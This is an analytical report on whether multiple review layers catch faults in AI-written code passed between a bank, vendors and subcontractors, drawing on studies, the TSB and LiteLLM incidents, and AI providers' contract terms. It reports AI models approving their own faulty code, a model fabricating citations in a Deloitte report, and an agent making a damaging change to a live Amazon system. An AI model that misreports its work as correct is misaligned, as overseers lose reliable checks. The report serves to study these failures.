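Separate teams make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

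Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the specification's 15 conditions. Many of them computed the circle that passes through three points, when the condition called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different programming languages contained this same error. All 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests, so those tests missed it too.

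In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such overlap reduces protection. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and let the programs vote on each output. With five programs voting, reliability rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, they achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The overlap was also stronger on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what a problem allows, and ordinary tests are most likely to leave these out.

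*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. When some of the models graded others, they overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. An AI reviewer that would have made the coding agent's mistake is likely to approve it for the same reason.

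It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had made them. But Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies used different tasks and measures, and both tested models well behind those of late 2026.

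When models disagree, the result also depends on how their verdicts are combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it. A vendor could instead let any one reviewer block a change, but if three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 6% of correct changes, together they will hold up about 17% of them.

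A model that checks its own work has even more in common with the author. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert short pieces of old Python code to the current version without changing its behaviour. They then showed each model its own conversions, without saying whose they were, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 conversions (32%) in which a known trap had changed the behaviour. One model approved every such error it had made and several approved none, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Some models correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions but still said the behaviour was the same.

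Tests can also repeat the code's mistakes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code caught 14%. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so both rates are probably lower than in everyday work. The difference still matters for the subcontractor, whose agent wrote the release function and then its tests.

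An additional layer can even make the code worse if the reviewer can edit it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another correct them without running the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, the share that passed hidden tests fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. A weaker reviewer may replace correct code with faulty code, so adding a second model is not a safeguard in itself.

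### Why people check less when others check too

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group than when working alone. It is more likely when nobody can identify an individual's contribution, when contributions duplicate each other, and when a colleague already performs well. A reviewer in the middle of a chain may face all three conditions.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for the effect in people who worked with a robot. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with its findings marked in red. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average,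 while those who worked alone found 4.2.

The two groups spent about the same time on each board, looked at about as much of it, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people in the robot group looked without paying full attention, though they didn't measure attention directly. Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment also suggests that time may not be a reliable measure of care. Review logs that record how long a change was open would not reveal this kind of lapse.

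The experiment was small, and the students' detection rate fell by only about a fifth, much less than it would have to fall for several reviewers to catch less than one careful reviewer. The same proportional fall would take a reviewer who catches 60% of faults down to about 47%, and three independent reviewers who each catch 47% would together miss only 15%. The robot and the student together also did better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the student found about three more, while students working alone found about 80% of all defects.

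Other experiments have found no loafing. In an earlier study that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags equally well alone, with another person or with a robot. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched noisy images for a rare letter, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In one, 60 people worked either alone or in what they believed was a pair, without seeing their partner's results. Members of pairs tried as hard as solo inspectors. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two solo inspectors working independently.

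In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks from a very reliable partner. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who went first. Inspectors working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. Pairs again found far more than individuals.

Cymek also summarises earlier, less encouraging studies. When supervising a simulated chemical plant, two people together cross-checked no more of the automated decisions than one person alone. In another study, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. Second inspectors also made much less effort when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts and had other tasks to do at the same time.

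Loafing therefore seems most likely when the later checker is busy and can see that a usually reliable colleague has already approved the work. A vendor's engineer who receives code with passing tests and a recorded approval is in much the same position. None of these experiments involved code or work passed between companies, so the size of the effect in outsourcing is unknown.

Companies can also skip the check, which the participants in these experiments could not easily do. Suppose the vendor and the bank both leave review to the subcontractor, whose reviewer has become less careful and catches only 47% of faults. Then 53% get through, which is clearly worse than with one careful review. Skipped layers and shared blind spots therefore look like greater dangers than a modest loss of attention at every layer.

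### Whether people feel answerable to an AI reviewer

Engineers take care over code partly because colleagues will judge it. In *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), 20 engineers submitted their own code, received reviews from two or three peers, and then discussed a ChatGPT review of the same code. Criticism from peers provoked stronger emotions than the ChatGPT review, and engineers managed these emotions partly because they felt accountable for the code. The ChatGPT review took less emotional effort to process but could take more mental effort. The researchers recommend using AI to support reviewers while keeping people accountable to one another.

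For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 engineers and then compared peer review with AI-assisted review in focus groups. Engineers said personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation made them feel accountable for quality. In peer review, this individual feeling became a shared one once colleagues began to discuss the code. AI-assisted review interrupted that process because engineers did not feel they could be accountable to a language model.

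*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including a large European bank, about how they expected code review to change over the next five years. Many expected AI to make the first pass and people to remain responsible for the result. One doubted that AI could both write and review code, saying "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Another expected to have to review the AI's review as well as the code.

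These studies rely on small groups or predictions, and none measured whether weaker feelings of accountability let more faults through. They also concern colleagues in the same team or company. A subcontractor's engineer never meets the bank's staff, so replacing the human reviewer with a model may remove the only person the engineer feels answerable to.

### Why the companies cannot see the gap

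A check that misses every fault is recorded as a pass, just like a check of code with no faults. If the bank's acceptance tests find nothing wrong, the bank may conclude that the vendor reviews code well, and the vendor may conclude the same about the subcontractor. Each pass then gives both companies more reason to check less next time.

When a fault appears, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, uses an account in which a person is to blame for a harm if that person's faulty action caused it. When many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to find anyone who was both at fault and a cause of the harm. In the bank's case, everyone from the subcontractor's engineer to the bank's testers contributed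 to the loss, but each can point to a reasonable step they took, such as following the work order or running the agreed tests.

Cooper and colleagues discuss three other barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. A coding agent makes blaming the computer more tempting because "the agent left it out" is true, even though it doesn't explain why nobody noticed.

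Many hands would be a problem even if everyone could see the whole chain, but Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), add that usually nobody can. They call the limit of what one organisation can see of the others in its chain the "accountability horizon". The bank can see the vendor and perhaps the subcontractor's name, but not the prompt or the review. It cannot ask for a better review if it doesn't know who reviews the code, or whether anyone does.

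Widder and Nafus, in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), help explain why engineers don't fill the gap themselves. They interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their role or their power. Building systems from modules encouraged them to leave such questions to whoever came before or after them in the chain. The interviews were about the possible harms of AI systems, not faults in code. But an engineer whose job is to deliver one function could easily treat the question of who is allowed to use it the same way.

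Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, examine what parties in an AI supply chain can do once harm occurs and how much that depends on their power. They distinguish stopping the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The bank could stop the harm by switching off the release function. It would need the vendor, and probably the subcontractor, to correct the code, and compensation would depend on its contract with the vendor. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains grew without an overall design, which lets the stronger parties take on little responsibility, but that people could design them differently. They study AI products built from other companies' models and data, so their analysis applies to outsourced code by analogy.

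### When more layers do help

Even overlapping layers usually catch something extra. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three from their 48 programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of single-program failures. Voting protected well against mistakes unique to one program but poorly against a common misunderstanding. The shared error survived, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

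Using a different reviewer also seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model together found 57%. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not verify some of the session records.

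Layers that do different tasks should overlap less than layers that repeat the same task. A reviewer reads the release function, a tester logs in as a junior clerk and tries to release a payment, and a monitoring system raises an alert when an unusual account releases one. The tester could catch the bank's fault without reading the code, and the monitoring system could catch it even if the tester forgot to try. If the test found only half of the faults missed by a reviewer who catches 60%, it would cut the share of faults that survive from 40% to 20%. But someone has to give the tester the rule about authorised staff, which the reviewer lacked.

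One careful check of a whole system is also rarely possible. No one can read and understand all the code in a large bank, so companies divide it into modules that separate teams can build, test and replace. This lets specialists do the checking and makes faults easier to isolate. Hopkins and colleagues count a lack of modularity among the weaknesses of AI supply chains because it makes failures harder to find and correct.

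A good division of the work could even have prevented the bank's loss. If every function that moves money had to check permissions through one shared component, the vendor could have had a specialist examine that component closely. A simple automated rule could then have rejected any function that didn't call it, including the subcontractor's, whether or not the work order mentioned authorised staff.

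## What happened when companies relied on one another's assurances?

The best-documented failure of this kind, at the British bank TSB, did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, later issued a *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank and another *Final Notice* (2023) to its chief information officer. The notices describe who assured whom that the platform was ready. Companies rarely publish such exchanges with their suppliers, and these became public through an official investigation.

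### TSB and the 85 companies behind its supplier

TSB used to run on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB planned to move to a British version of Sabadell's platform. TSB contracted SABIS, the joint name for two Sabadell subsidiaries, to design, build, test and then operate the platform. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, 11 of which supplied functions that banking rules class as critical or important. SABIS was responsible to TSB for their work, but TSB had no contract with them.

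SABIS had never managed services from British subcontractors, and TSB had little experience of overseeing suppliers on a project of this size. TSB's list of 22 risks to the programme did not explicitly cover either weakness, and TSB never changed the list.

In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer told the board in a monthly report that the bank still could not understand the risks it ran by relying on SABIS and SABIS's suppliers. SABIS accepted that TSB might not be able to see enough of those risks. By February 2018 SABIS's method for managing its suppliers still did not meet TSB's outsourcing policy. A few services, including mobile banking and cash machines, had already moved to the new platform and had problems, in some cases because of defects that testing had missed. Despite these warnings, TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

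### How an expectation became an assurance

Shortly before the migration, TSB asked SABIS for "comfort" that the platform would perform as agreed. On 4 April, SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered most critical to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and their answers went up the chain.

| Date in 2018 | From and to | What the assurance contained | What the recipient did not get |
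|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 April | Three critical suppliers, to SABIS | Statements of confidence, mostly with tasks or tests outstanding | Confirmation that those tasks were finished |
| 5 April | SABIS, to TSB's chief information officer | A letter with early test results, a prediction about the remaining tests and a summary of the suppliers' replies | The replies themselves, and any reply from the fourth supplier |
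| 17 April | Chief information officer, to the board | One paragraph stating that SABIS was prepared, had confirmed that it would meet its obligations in time, and could be relied upon | The letter |

The version given to the board was the firmest. SABIS wrote in its letter that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern" in the unfinished tests. It was still waiting for the fourth supplier but did not expect a problem. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, then told the board that SABIS "is prepared" for the migration and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." His paragraph did show that SABIS was promising to meet its obligations in time for the migration, not reporting that it had met them. But it mentioned neither the unfinished tests nor the suppliers' caveats. TSB's staff had filed the letter in an electronic archive of evidence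 but left it out of the board's papers, even though the memo recommending the migration ran to 972 pages.

Some of the predictions came true. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, and SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April. But the board also gave up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system, on 10 April, and TSB would be practically unable to reverse the migration once it was complete. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Abarca for not asking SABIS for an updated letter, or for further formal statements from the suppliers, before the board's final decision on 18 April. He also relied on the suppliers' replies without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. The suppliers' contracts followed the regulator's outsourcing rules, but this did not excuse him. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had run its Spanish company before joining TSB. The regulator did not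 find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly.

The tests also had a gap. The platform ran on two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test speed and reliability with both running, but a few weeks before the migration SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB informally agreed. Nobody recorded the decision or took it to the committee that was supposed to make it, because TSB's technology staff saw it as a purely technical matter. After the migration, errors in how the two centres were set up cut off customers using the app or the website. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that TSB had missed a chance to find some of these errors beforehand. The bank's acceptance tests in the invented example had a similar gap.

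TSB's business units assessed their own readiness, a risk department reviewed those assessments, and internal auditors reviewed both. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. Yet the executives signed identical statements of readiness, except that Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS. Some of the risk and audit reviews covered only part of the programme or a single moment in it, and nobody seems to have told the board about these limits when they mattered.

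At least one outside check produced a clear warning. In September 2017 a consulting firm calculated that, at the current pace, the platform would need another 33 weeks to pass all its user tests, or 23 weeks if TSB cut the number of tests to about 38,800. TSB's revised plan kept slightly more tests than that, yet expected to finish most of them by the end of December, about two months earlier than the firm's shorter estimate. The plan included no analysis to support its assumptions. More reports would not have helped with that, since TSB already had the estimate it needed from the firm.

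### Who bore the cost at TSB

The failure affected all 550 TSB branches and 1.9 million of the bank's customers, and normal service did not return until December 2018. According to the Bank of England, two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority imposed £18.9 million of this, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, imposed £29.75 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. British rules make senior bank managers personally answerable for the areas they run, and Abarca was fined £81,620 after the same 30% discount.

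The fines were a fairly small part of the damage. TSB (2019) reported post-migration costs of £330.2 million, including compensation, extra staff, fraud and lost income. The BBC's *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos* (2019) attributed about £125 million of that to compensating customers and fixing their problems, and £49 million to fraud and operational losses. About 80,000 customers switched to other banks in 2018, 30,000 more than the year before.

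TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, or 46% of those costs. That is a high share, but Sabadell owned both companies, so the money stayed within one group. An independent vendor would have had more reason to dispute the claim, and a small one might not have been able to pay it. The invented subcontractor, for example, whose fee was $600,000, could hardly cover the bank's $9 million loss.

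SABIS had built the platform and was responsible for testing it, but it paid no fine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the regulators had no enforcement powers over SABIS, so they followed their usual practice and fined the regulated firm, in this case the bank, for managing its supplier badly.

### What the TSB case means for AI-written code

The notices cover whether a whole platform was ready for use, not whether anyone read a particular change to the code. The weak assurances were one failing among several, alongside an overambitious timetable and poor preparation for emergencies, so a better letter might not have prevented the failure. The case is therefore an analogy for agent-written code and can't show how often similar assurances go wrong.

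The way the caveats disappeared does apply to AI-written code, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Suppose the bank in the invented example had asked, before going live, whether the subcontractor's code had been reviewed. The subcontractor could truthfully answer that every change had an approval. The vendor might pass this on as "our supplier confirms that all code has been reviewed", and a manager at the bank might enter "code review complete" in a report to the board. All three would have told the truth without claiming that a person had compared the release function with the rule about authorised staff.

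Coding agents could make this worse by producing more material to summarise. An agent can write tests, a description of the change and a favourable review in minutes. TSB's 972-page memo took people a great deal of work, and its length was at least some evidence of that, whereas an agent can produce a long report without anyone having done much work. The regulator wanted SABIS to provide statements of fact about completed work, including how it had controlled its own suppliers. A bank could likewise ask who read a particular function in an agent's code, which requirement they checked it against and what they found.

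### How a security check let attackers into LiteLLM

TSB asked its supplier for assurance, but companies often install open-source software without asking for any. In March 2026, attackers exploited this through LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. Developers typically download it millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk.

The company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, and its build system ran a version that attackers had tampered with. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. The tampered scanner could therefore read the passwords, and the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on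 PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

The first of two malicious LiteLLM versions appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code that searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's but did not belong to it. The company still called the attack "suspected" in that update and had hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate, so parts of its account may have changed since.

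LiteLLM's scanner ran in the same environment as the release passwords, so it could do more than accept or reject code. An AI reviewer allowed to run commands on a vendor's systems could pose a similar risk if attackers took control of it or a tool it uses.

The attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The company found no malicious code in its main codebase. A customer could therefore have reviewed all the public source code and still installed a malicious package. Outsourcing clients face the same risk whenever they receive a finished package and cannot match it to the reviewed code.

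Whether LiteLLM's users were affected depended mostly on whether they had pinned its version. Those who ran its official container image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions, were not affected, and neither were those who built the software from source. The people at risk had installed or upgraded the package that day without specifying a version. Some may not have known that they used LiteLLM, since other software, including frameworks for building AI agents, could install it automatically. A subcontractor whose engineers used such a framework could have exposed its client's passwords without ever having heard of LiteLLM. All of this could have happened without AI-written code, and the companies don't attribute the malicious code to a coding agent in their accounts.

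### What happened at Mercor, and what the lawsuits allege

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a security breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Nolan linked the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Security researchers thought the two groups had begun to work together, but nobody had established publicly how Lapsus$ got the data, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims.

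Lawsuits began on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. By 22 April there were at least seven proposed class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. HR Dive describes the plaintiffs in several early cases as contractors who had found work through Mercor. According to the Compliance Hub website's summary of the first five suits, no court had found any defendant liable. The summary is a secondary account and misdates the LiteLLM attack by three days.

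Most of the early suits blame only Mercor. In one, Lisa Gill alleges that the company did not require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt sensitive data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. Her proposed class covers more than 40,000 people. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that her complaint names LiteLLM as the way in. These allegations are consistent, since stolen passwords do more damage at a company that lacks such protections. A later suit focuses on how much sensitive material Mercor had gathered in one place, including recorded interviews and facial data. It is described in *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the suit.

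Heidi White and Kristen Beltran are suing Mercor in Texas, along with two companies further up the supply chain. One is the company behind LiteLLM, and the other is Delve, a compliance firm through which LiteLLM had obtained two security certifications. These were SOC 2, a type of audit report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The plaintiffs allege that Delve had fabricated at least 494 compliance reports since about 2023, using identical templates with the auditor's conclusions filled in before customers had supplied any evidence. They also allege that Delve invented records of board meetings and security tests, and that LiteLLM displayed the resulting certifications to users such as Mercor as proof of good security.

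If that is true, the chain of assurance resembles TSB's, except that it began with invented claims rather than suppliers' expectations. A template became an audit report, the report became a certificate, and LiteLLM put the certificate on its website. Compliance Hub writes that Mercor relied on these certificates in choosing LiteLLM, but gives no evidence that anyone at Mercor looked at them. Mercor was not a customer of Delve. After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new certification through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission, but it is weak evidence of one, because any company would want to leave a certifier facing such accusations, whether or not they were true.

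Even honestly issued certificates might not have stopped the attack. An auditor who sampled LiteLLM's controls could have confirmed that it scanned its code for security problems. But the auditor would have had to ask what else the scanner could access to find the weakness.

The people whose data leaked have borne much of the harm so far, though they had no say in which libraries Mercor installed. They may receive little compensation. Compliance Hub cites a survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which companies typically paid $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people, that would total $40,000 to $200,000, although the sensitivity of this data could push a settlement higher. Mercor may have suffered more from its customers' reaction than it would from such a settlement, since Meta suspended all work with it indefinitely.

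### When AI did the work

AI-written work was not the known cause in either of these chains, but it was in an Australian case, where the product was a report and not software. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the country's employment department about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Its 2025 report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed only in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work.

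Deloitte was responsible for the text, however much of it the model had produced. Its own reviewers missed the errors, and so did the department, which accepted and published the report. A researcher at the University of Sydney found them. Deloitte had to correct the report and agreed to refund part of its fee, but the department still paid most of it. The case resembles outsourced coding because a client paid a services firm that used another company's model. But the researcher could find the errors because the report was public and its references were easy to look up, whereas hardly anyone outside the chain can read the code in a bank's payments module.

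Amazon's case involved software but no outside vendor. Press reports linked a 13-hour outage of one of its cloud services in December 2025 to Kiro, its own coding agent, which engineers had allowed to change a live system. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the agent, and began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. In March 2026, after reporters linked outages on its shopping site to AI tools, Amazon said that only one incident had involved such a tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

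Amazon supplied the agent, employed the engineers and ran the systems that failed, so it could examine every log and had nobody else to sue. People outside the company still disagreed with it about the cause of the failure. The two explanations can also both be true, because an agent can make a bad change only if somebody has given it permission. In an outsourcing chain, the subcontractor would hold the agent's logs and the bank would hold the live system's records, and each would have a financial interest in the answer.

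### Why the full chain has no public case

There appears to be no well-documented public case of agent-written code passing through a services vendor and then harming the client. Such harm may still be rare, or it may not have come to light yet. Large vendors have used coding agents widely only since about 2025, and a missing authorisation check can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

It could also mean that nobody outside the chain hears about it. A client that loses money has little to gain from telling its customers that a supplier's supplier made the mistake, since customers will blame the client anyway. The vendor wants to keep its reputation and the contract. If the two agree on a discount or free repairs, they don't need to involve a court or regulator. Contracts can also require the parties to keep disputes confidential or settle them in private arbitration.

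The client may often not know that it has such a case. The record that an agent wrote the code can be lost at delivery, after which the fault looks like any other programming error. An investigator would have to get the session log from a subcontractor that has no contract with the client and does not want to incriminate itself. With so many parties involved, the client may eventually be told only of "a defect in the release function".

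A full account of a failure can take years to appear, even when the failure is front-page news. TSB's customers noticed problems within hours, but the Prudential Regulation Authority did not publish its account of the bank's failings until December 2022, four years and eight months later. Its notice to Abarca followed in April 2023. At that pace, the public would not get a full account of a failure in December 2026 until the summer of 2031.

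## What do the contracts say about faulty AI-written code?

Companies rarely make these disputes public, so their contracts are the best guide to who would pay. In the invented example, the bank has a contract with the vendor, the vendor with the subcontractor, and the subcontractor with the model provider. A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so the bank has a contractual claim only against the vendor.

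Model providers publish their standard terms, but services vendors rarely publish their client contracts, and most of what outsiders know about those contracts comes from the law firms that negotiate them. A vendor the size of Cognizant can probably negotiate special terms with a model provider, but a subcontractor that spends $60,000 a year has probably accepted the standard terms.

### What Anthropic promises its customers

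Suppose the subcontractor's agent runs on a model from Anthropic. Clause D.3 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before it uses or shares them. Outputs include any code the agent writes. The clause doesn't require a person to read every change, so the subcontractor could decide that passing tests is enough.

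The "customer" is the organisation that holds the account, here the subcontractor. The bank commissioned the software, but it is not Anthropic's customer and has no contractual right to enforce clause D.3. Anthropic has little reason to enforce it either, since it loses nothing if the subcontractor skips the review. The clause mainly protects Anthropic. If the subcontractor complains about faulty code, Anthropic can answer that the subcontractor agreed to evaluate it.

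Under clause L.2, Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". This means it gives no warranty (a contractual promise about the quality of what a company delivers). The subcontractor therefore can't prove that Anthropic broke the contract just by showing that the agent left out an authorisation check.

Clause K contains an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment if a third party claims that the outputs, or the customer's paid use of the service, violate its intellectual property rights. That would help if another software company accused the subcontractor of copying its code, but not with the stolen $9 million, because the theft did not involve intellectual property. The promise covers only the customer, its staff and its legal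 successors. If the other software company sued the bank for running copied code, the bank would have to rely on an indemnity from the vendor.

Clause L.3 limits all claims except those under the indemnity. Neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The subcontractor's cap would be $60,000, or $15,000 if it had been a customer for only three months. Neither side owes anything for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the loss.

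### How OpenAI's and GitHub's terms compare

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 divides the risk in much the same way, as do the standard terms that GitHub has applied to its AI features, including its coding assistant Copilot, since 27 April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | GitHub (standard terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the code | Customer | Customer | User, who must review, test and validate it |
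| Warranty | None for outputs | None for outputs, but the service must match its documentation | None |
| Indemnity from the provider | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Most the provider owes on other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No amount stated |
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with some exceptions | Excluded |

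The subcontractor could rely on OpenAI's warranty for the service only if the documentation had promised that the agent would add authorisation checks. Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, so an agent's failure to apply a rule nobody had given it is unlikely to qualify.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version of OpenAI's agreement, effective 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, this version still excludes indirect losses and limits recovery to the amount paid in the previous twelve months.

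OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The May 2025 agreement still makes them solely responsible but drops the phrase about human review. The change probably matters little, since customers could already decide when review was appropriate.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products. OpenAI warns that code from Codex may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones. Users of its agentic features must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions, limits and a review of what the agent did. Code that releases a bank's payments seems to need close oversight. But the oversight rule doesn't mention Codex, and even if it covers coding sessions,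 the subcontractor owes the duty to OpenAI, not the bank.

GitHub's standard terms don't cover most corporate purchases. Businesses that buy directly come under a separate agreement, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*. GitHub advertises an indemnity against intellectual property claims over Copilot's suggestions, provided the customer has turned on a filter that detects duplicates of existing code. An engineer who used a personal account for the bank's work might not have that protection, and could be the "user" who has to review and test the code.

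The companies also treat pre-release products differently. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) explains that in July 2025 the company extended its indemnity, without a cap, to pre-release software and its outputs for customers on its corporate agreements. A subcontractor that tries a preview of a new coding agent on a client's project may therefore have less protection than it expects.

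### When the subcontractor has to protect the model provider

The customer also indemnifies the model provider. If the bank sued the provider directly, the provider could try to pass the claim back to the subcontractor, its customer.

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims related to "Customer Content". The 2023 terms used that phrase for both inputs and outputs, but their indemnity mentioned only inputs, so OpenAI appears to have widened what customers must cover. GitHub's standard terms expressly require customers to cover claims arising from AI output that users build into their products.

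Anthropic's version covers claims related to the customer's inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's rules, and doesn't mention outputs. But the prompt is an input, and the prompt left out the rule about authorised staff, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about the missing check relates to the prompt.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its liability cap to these indemnities. A subcontractor whose contract with the vendor limits its liability to $600,000 could in principle still owe its model provider several million. The risk seems remote, since the bank would first have to win a case against a company it has no contract with.

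### When correcting the code weakens the indemnity

Reviewers often change an agent's code, which can affect the AI provider's promise to cover intellectual property claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an exclusion for modified output, but word it differently.

Anthropic's indemnity does not apply "to the extent the Customer Claim arises from" causes that include "modifications made by Customer to the Services or Outputs", so this exclusion depends on whether the customer's change caused the claim. OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. The wording of OpenAI's exclusion does not require the change to have caused the claim, and it applies to changes made by anyone, including the vendor or the bank.

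Suppose the subcontractor's reviewer had noticed the missing authorisation check and added four lines to the release function, and another company later claimed that the agent had copied the function's date-handling code from its product. Anthropic would still have to defend the subcontractor, because the claim doesn't concern the four new lines. OpenAI could refuse on the grounds that the reviewer had modified the output.

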